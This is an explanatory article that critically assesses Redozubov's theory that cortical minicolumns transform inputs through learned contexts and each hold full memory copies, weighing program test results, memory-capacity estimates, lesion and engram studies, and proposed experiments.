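Khurtin and Prasad's 2024 program comes closer to testing Redozubov's central claim. They used 242 icons to train it on transformations, then showed it 16 unrelated pictures from a computer game, each once in its original position. The program then had to recognize each picture after a transformation it had learned only from the icons.

When the pictures only moved up, down or sideways, the program identified every picture and every shift, first with 289 possible shifts and then with 1,089. So it had learned rules from examples and could apply them to new objects. But this was the easiest case, because every pixel in the shifted picture had exactly one counterpart in the original.

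The program did less well when Khurtin and Prasad added rotations of 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which brought the number of transformations to 4,356. It misidentified 15 of the pictures in roughly 1% to 14% of cases, and the remaining one in 33%, usually mistaking it for a play button icon. Errors became more common as the pictures moved away from the centre. Khurtin and Prasad describe the model as only a concept. They also thank Redozubov for guidance in interpreting the results, so the test wasn't fully independent.

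In a 2026 study, the program learned rotations from a different set of icons and was attached to a convolutional network that had learned only upright digits. On its own, the network recognized 98.87% of upright MNIST digits but only 19.84% of digits rotated by 90 degrees. With eight contexts, one for each rotation from 0 to 157.5 degrees in steps of 22.5, accuracy never fell below 95.34%. The contexts transferred from icons to digits without retraining, which is the strongest result for the model so far.

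The test was easier than these figures make it seem. The program keeps a winning context and applies it to the pictures that follow until another context does better. Khurtin and Prasad rotated all 10,000 digits by the same angle in each test, so one good context could work for thousands of pictures. A test with mixed angles would be harder. They also kept the rotations below 180 degrees, the angle at which a 6 looks like a 9, and compared the program only with a network that hadn't trained on rotated digits.

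When Khurtin and Prasad added contexts for shifts, bringing the total to 1,800, the program's lowest accuracy on rotated digits dropped to 81.95%, even though none of the test digits were shifted. Each extra context is another chance to find a false match, and Redozubov imagines a zone with about a million contexts. Better rules and a more selective memory might help, but the result suggests that the simple version may not scale well.

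On Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the contexts also reduced accuracy on upright pictures, from 85.28% for the network alone to 76.24%. When the pictures were rotated a quarter-turn, the network alone recognized only 10.53%, about the same as guessing among the ten types of clothing, and the contexts again improved accuracy greatly.

### Neural networks and the combinatorial explosion

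Redozubov and Klepikov argued in 2020 that a neural network that tried to remember all the signs of things would run into a combinatorial explosion. This has turned out to be a poor prediction of what networks could achieve. By late 2026, trained networks hold conversations in many languages, interpret photographs, write working software and prove previously unproved theorems. The situations they handle are far too varied for their training data to include them all.

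The argument failed because a network learns partial descriptions that it can reuse in new combinations, rather than memorizing a list of signs. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the description of each word changes according to the words around it. This somewhat resembles Redozubov's re-description by context, but the network learns it during training without a separate unit for every rule. Khurtin and Prasad object that "context" in such networks means the most useful part of the input, while in their model it means a set of transformation rules. They are right about this difference, but it doesn't make the prediction correct.

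The fall to 19.84% shows that the narrower criticism about rotation still holds. Training on rotated copies works, but a network that could reuse a rotation rule for every new object might need fewer examples.

### Learning from few examples

Morzhakov and Redozubov state, without offering evidence, that neural networks need more training examples than people do. For language, they are clearly right about the amount of data. A child hears about tens of millions of words while learning to speak fluently, whereas developers train large language models on trillions.

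Experiments with handwriting also provide evidence. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a convolutional network 13.5%, and a program that built characters out of pen strokes 3.3%. The program had learned from other alphabets how people draw and how their drawings vary, so it didn't have to learn this again for each new character.

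That supports Redozubov's view that knowing how things vary makes it possible to learn from few examples, but it doesn't support minicolumns in particular, since the program had nothing like them. Large language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but only after enormous initial training, so the size of the human advantage depends on whether one counts what the learner already knew. In its one direct comparison on a small training set, the contextual model tied with a convolutional network that had trained on transformed copies.

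## Memory in every minicolumn and the evidence from neuroscience

After a minicolumn transforms the description of a tilted cup into that of an upright one, it has to check whether the result matches anything in memory. If the zone kept its memory in one shared store, a million minicolumns would have to send their interpretations there at about the same time. Redozubov and Klepikov avoid this by giving every minicolumn a complete copy of the zone's memory. They state that the copies are not a precaution against damage.

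They call this active memory. A program reads a computer's memory by supplying an address and getting back the contents. Active memory receives a pattern instead, and responds if it recognizes the pattern.

The hologram in the title of Redozubov's 2017 chapter is a loose analogy for these copies. Smith (2003), in *Pribram's Holonomic Theory of Memory*, points out that half a hologram shows the entire image at half the clarity. Half of one of Redozubov's zones, by contrast, would keep its memory in full detail but lose half its contexts. The 2020 comparison with a blockchain fits better, because every computer in a blockchain network holds the whole record.

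### Keeping a million copies the same

The scheme wouldn't work if the copies were filled in the simplest way, with each minicolumn storing its own interpretation of whatever arrives. Suppose someone first sees a cup tilted by 30 degrees. The minicolumn that leaves images unchanged stores a tilted cup, and the one that undoes a 30-degree tilt stores an upright cup. When the cup next appears upright, the first minicolumn compares it with the stored tilted cup. The second turns it 30 degrees the other way and compares the result with the stored upright cup. Neither finds a match, and no other minicolumn does either.

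All the minicolumns therefore have to store the same description. The zone must select one interpretation and deliver it to every minicolumn, and each minicolumn must store it without applying its own rule. Redozubov and Klepikov don't describe this step.

In their model, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, generates an identifier for each memory. The identifier carries information such as time and place, and it spreads across the cortex. According to the group's own account, quoted by a member of Numenta's forum in the thread *Interesting A(G)I attempt*, the hippocampus stores no memories, and a memory forms in the cortex where identifier and information meet. If both reach every minicolumn, each minicolumn can record the same information under the same identifier.

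A shared key doesn't repair a faulty copy of the memory. Computers in a blockchain exchange records and follow a rule for which version counts, but the 2020 paper describes no equivalent. If each minicolumn missed one event in a thousand, it would have about ten gaps after 10,000 events, and the gaps would differ from one minicolumn to the next. The model could probably tolerate that, because neighbors with similar contexts would hold the entries a minicolumn missed. Delivering the entries looks like a harder problem, because they have to travel sideways through the cortex, where connections are sparse.

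### Receptor clusters as switches

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly by changing its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Redozubov instead adopts a theory by the St. Petersburg researcher A. N. Radchenko, who proposed in *Information mechanisms of neuron and neural memory* (2002) that memory is based on changes of shape in the neuron's membrane.

Radchenko (2006) develops the mechanism in detail in *The information key to brain memory problem*. Receptors are proteins in the membrane that react to neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal each other. Some receptors drift out of the synapse and gather in clusters nearby. Small amounts of neurotransmitter reach each cluster from one or two dozen surrounding synapses and other sources, and when enough arrives at once, the cluster changes shape. If an excitatory signal holds it in the new shape for long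 enough, the receptors stick together and the cluster records a 1. Otherwise it returns to its original shape and records a 0.

To read the record, the brain sends the same combination of signals again. A cluster that can still move triggers a nerve impulse and a stuck cluster doesn't, so ones are read as zeros and zeros as ones. Radchenko suggests that inhibitory synapses switch them back.

Redozubov and Klepikov describe the cluster more simply, as a key that responds to one exact combination of neurotransmitters by slightly changing the voltage of the dendrite, the branch of the neuron it sits on. Axons and dendrites cross at random throughout a minicolumn, so a given combination could occur in a vast number of places. The voltage changes are around a thousandth of a volt, too small for present instruments to detect across the whole cortex. That would explain why nobody has observed the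 process, but it isn't evidence that the process exists.

A 2015 experiment on mice is evidence against Radchenko's conclusion that the theory of changing synapses is unnecessary. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tagged synapses in the motor cortex that had grown stronger while the mice learned a task, then used light to shrink them. The mice lost the skill. They kept it when the synapses shrunk were ones in the same region that had been tagged during a different task. Radchenko could reply that the surrounding synapses determine which signals reach a receptor cluster, so shrinking them makes the record unreadable. Even so, the experiment directly links changing synapses to a particular memory, and there is no such evidence for receptor clusters.

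Arshavsky (2021), in *Memory*, warns that what neuroscientists accept about functions such as memory rests largely on prior assumptions. This is a reason to keep considering alternatives to the synaptic theory, but the warning applies to the receptor-cluster theory too.

### A gigabyte in a hundred neurons

Redozubov and Klepikov estimate that a minicolumn can store about one gigabyte. They don't show the calculation, but they say that a very detailed diary of a whole life would fill three thousand books, which is about one book every ten days for eighty years. At a third of a megabyte per book, the diary would take up a gigabyte.

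A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, or 80 million for each of a minicolumn's hundred neurons. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, each synapse would have to hold 8,000 bits. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and estimated that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Choosing which of a thousand candidate neurons to connect to adds only about 10 bits, so the total is still more than 500 times too small. A minicolumn with a gigabyte of memory therefore needs some other store, and receptor clusters are an appealing candidate because a neuron could have far more of them than synapses.

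However, it doesn't have nearly enough by Radchenko's own estimate of 10,000 to a million clusters per neuron, each holding one bit.

| Store | Bits per neuron | Capacity of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for one gigabyte | 80 million | 1,000 megabytes |
| Receptor clusters | 10,000 to 1 million | 0.1 to 12.5 megabytes |
| Synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 47,000 | 0.6 megabytes |

More complicated chemical codes wouldn't close the gap. If a cluster can only be stuck or free, a hundred million clusters hold at most a hundred million bits, however complex the signal that operates each one. Space is also a problem, because Radchenko describes large clusters as 0.5 to 2 micrometres across. Eighty million of the smallest of these would cover about 16 square millimetres of membrane, but a cortical neuron has perhaps a few hundredths of a square millimetre.

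Redozubov could drop the gigabyte figure, since the matching scheme doesn't require a record of a whole lifetime. The 2017 program described each image with 32 numbers. At one byte per number, ten thousand remembered shapes would take up 0.32 megabytes, which would fit even in the synapses. A full copy in every minicolumn is therefore not absurd if the zone's memory is small. The design would still be very inefficient, because a million minicolumns would use their capacity to store the same thing.

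### Lesions and lost knowledge

Redozubov and Klepikov first cite the work of the American psychologist Karl Lashley as evidence that memory has no particular location. Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed different parts of their cortex and found no single spot that held the memory. This would make sense if every minicolumn held a full copy. But Lashley also found that the rats did worse the more cortex he removed, whereas a zone full of complete copies should remember just as much with half its minicolumns gone. Redozubov could attribute the decline to lost contexts. A more ordinary explanation is that rats find their way by sight, touch and smell, so their memories of a maze are stored in many areas.

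Other memories do have a location. In the 1980s, David McCormick and Richard Thompson showed that a small lesion in a rabbit's cerebellum eliminated its learned blink to a tone but left its reflex blink intact. This refutes the broader statement that every attempt to find where the brain stores memory has failed, but not the full-copy claim, because the cerebellum isn't part of the cortex.

Redozubov and Klepikov also write that memory usually doesn't suffer in stroke patients. But memory problems are common after strokes, and damage to the hippocampus or parts of the thalamus can cause severe amnesia. Some brain damage removes one kind of knowledge and spares another. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described patients who, after a brain infection, knew much more about objects than about living things. One could explain what a compass was but not what a parrot was.

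Redozubov can answer that different zones store different kinds of information, and that destroying a whole zone destroys all its copies. Semantic dementia, a disease that slowly destroys the front of the temporal lobes, is harder for the theory to explain. Patients tend to lose details before broad categories, so someone may still know that a duck is an animal but draw it with four legs. If every minicolumn held a full copy, the surviving copies would still record that a duck has two legs. The disease may corrupt every copy by damaging all the minicolumns at once, but a network that spreads each memory over many shared connections should lose it gradually without that added assumption.

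A 1973 study by Warrington and Angela Taylor, missing from the 2020 paper, is better evidence for Redozubov's model. People with damage to the back of the right hemisphere could recognize objects in ordinary photographs but had trouble when the photographs showed them from unusual angles. They still remembered the objects but had lost some of the ability to apply that memory to an odd view, much as a zone would if it lost contexts. But the result fits equally well with a brain that corrects for viewpoint in one area and stores objects in another, which wouldn't need a copy of the memory in every minicolumn.

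### What individual cells respond to

The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" comes from a 2005 study by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from the hippocampus and nearby areas in people with epilepsy. Redozubov and Klepikov use it to argue against the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. They write that the cell responded to everyone from the series *Friends* and to cats.

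The study found a cell that responded to various pictures of Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings, although it later responded to Lisa Kudrow, another actress in *Friends*. A different cell responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. Both cells were highly selective, even if neither stood for exactly one person. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* shows that a simple model neuron can also become extremely selective, so the finding doesn't require a new kind of processor. The finding is also weak evidence about minicolumns, because the cells were recorded in the hippocampus and minicolumns are a feature of the cortical sheet.

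Keiji Tanaka's work on monkeys is more relevant. In the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps to recognize objects, Tanaka found that neighboring cells respond to similar but slightly different features of shapes. Redozubov and Klepikov cite this as evidence that similar minicolumns lie close together. However, Tanaka's columns are about half a millimetre wide, ten times the width of a minicolumn, and their cells share a preference for certain shapes. In Redozubov's model, the cells of a minicolumn should instead share a transformation. For example, one minicolumn should respond to any familiar object tilted by 30 degrees, such as a cup, a jug or a shoe.

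In V1 the two kinds of column are hard to tell apart, and the columns Hubel and Wiesel found are consistent with both. An edge at 30 degrees would activate a detector for such edges, but it would also activate a minicolumn that turns the edge upright and finds an upright edge in memory.

V1 causes a different problem for the theory, which requires all the minicolumns there to receive the same input. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, so each patch receives signals from one part of the scene, and destroying the patch leaves a blind area there. Redozubov could treat each patch as a separate zone, but each zone would then have hundreds or thousands of contexts, not a million.

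### H.M. and the hippocampus

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of new events but kept many old ones. This is consistent with Redozubov's model, in which the operation would have stopped the supply of new identifiers but left the copies of old memories in the cortex intact.

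The operation also made Molaison lose many memories from the years just before it, which the model doesn't explain. If the cortex immediately stores an event in its final form, recent memories should survive as well as old ones. The usual explanation is that a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and the cortex gradually takes over. Molaison could still learn some skills, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror. *On the 'data stirring' role of the dentate gyrus of the hippocampus* notes that hippocampal damage generally spares skill learning and conditioning. The brain must therefore have ways to learn without hippocampal identifiers.

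To support the idea that identifiers contain a time and a place, Redozubov and Klepikov cite "place cells", which fire when a rat is in a certain location, and "time cells", which fire at certain moments during a delay. Many researchers have similar ideas. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, compares the mouse hippocampus to a card catalog, based on its own experiments. *Human brains use a storage trick to keep your memories* describes a model in which states of the hippocampal system serve as labels that point to content in the sensory cortex.

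*The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* (Rolls, 2017) gives the hippocampus a larger role than Redozubov's model does, in which it stores nothing. In Rolls's theory, a hippocampal region called CA3 links an object to a place after a single experience, so the hippocampus stores at least that link. CA3 can later recover the whole memory from any part of it.

Experiments on engram cells, which are identified cells that hold memory traces, don't establish whether the cortex stores one copy of each memory or many. In 2012, Xu Liu and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory labelled hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear one box. When they activated those cells with light in a different box, the mice froze. The light may have reactivated the memory itself or only its key. Either way, a key could work just as well if the cortex held a single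 copy of each memory.

### Whether minicolumns do anything of their own

Morzhakov and Redozubov say they "assume" a function for the minicolumn. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) takes a common and much simpler view, treating the whole minicolumn as the counterpart of one artificial neuron because its 80 to 100 cells reportedly respond in similar ways. This is awkward for Redozubov's model, which depends on those cells responding differently. If they all respond the same way, they can signal how strongly the minicolumn responds, but they can't express a detailed interpretation.

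A more basic doubt comes from mice, which can see edges even though neurons that prefer different angles lie mixed together in their visual cortex, without the orderly columns found in cats and monkeys. However, Hisato Maruoka and colleagues reported in 2017 that one layer of the mouse cortex contains narrow vertical clusters of cells of the same type, which tend to fire together and prefer similar angles. Mice may therefore have something like minicolumns, but a cluster of one cell type in one layer is far from a complete computer.

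Favorov and Kursun, in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns* (2025), come closer to Redozubov's view. In their model of the visual cortex, a column first transforms its input in layer 4, the main input layer, and the layers above combine the results into useful features. But they calculate that a single minicolumn has only 30 to 60 excitatory neurons in layer 4, too few for this transformation. Their model needs seven neighboring minicolumns working together, a group about 150 micrometres across. They also note that the branches of layer 4 cells and of the fibres that feed them spread wider than one minicolumn.

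Wiring data from mouse visual cortex also make the minicolumn look less independent. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of this tissue, with about 523 million synapses and recordings from some 75,000 neurons. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used it to show that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across layers and between visual areas, so the cells that work together are not confined to one minicolumn, at least in mice.

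Other research places the effects of context inside single neurons. A pyramidal cell has basal dendrites near its body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. In 1999, Matthew Larkum and colleagues found that the cell can fire a burst when input to the far end of the apical dendrite coincides with an impulse at the cell body. In Favorov and Kursun's model, the apical dendrites receive signals from other columns, which guide the cell towards features that its surroundings help to predict. In *An operating principle of the cerebral cortex*, Rvachev proposes that a single pyramidal cell recognizes patterns through clusters of active synapses on its basal dendrites.

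In this research, context means signals from elsewhere that strengthen a response or steer learning. These signals don't transform the input, for example by turning a tilted cup upright. The research still weakens the case for the minicolumn as the basic processor. Redozubov and Klepikov themselves insist that a real neuron is far more complicated than the simple adder in early neural networks. If one neuron can recognize patterns and take account of context, the theory needs a further reason for treating a hundred of them as the unit.

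### Experiments that could test the model

Researchers could teach a monkey to recognize new objects, each from only one angle, and then record from many neighboring minicolumns while showing the objects from other angles. If Redozubov is right, a given angle should activate the same minicolumns for every familiar object, and unfamiliar objects should activate them much less. If each group of cells instead kept its preference for certain objects or shapes as the angle changed, the zone would look like a set of detectors. The test wouldn't require measuring the small voltages in the dendrites, because a minicolumn has to send its result to other cells as ordinary nerve impulses.

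Testing the claim that every minicolumn holds a full copy of the memory requires a different experiment. Researchers could silence a small patch of a zone while the animal learned a new object, then let the patch recover. Because the minicolumns there would not have stored the new object, the animal should fail to recognize it at the angles they handle, yet still recognize older objects at those angles. If it recognized the new object at every angle, either the silenced minicolumns acquired the memory later or the zone didn't depend on separate copies.

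To test whether receptor clusters store memories, researchers would have to prevent the clusters from forming in animals while leaving the synapses free to change. If the animals could still form lasting memories, Radchenko's mechanism would be unnecessary. If they couldn't, researchers would still have to show that breaking up particular clusters after learning erased one memory and left others intact, as Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues did with synapses.
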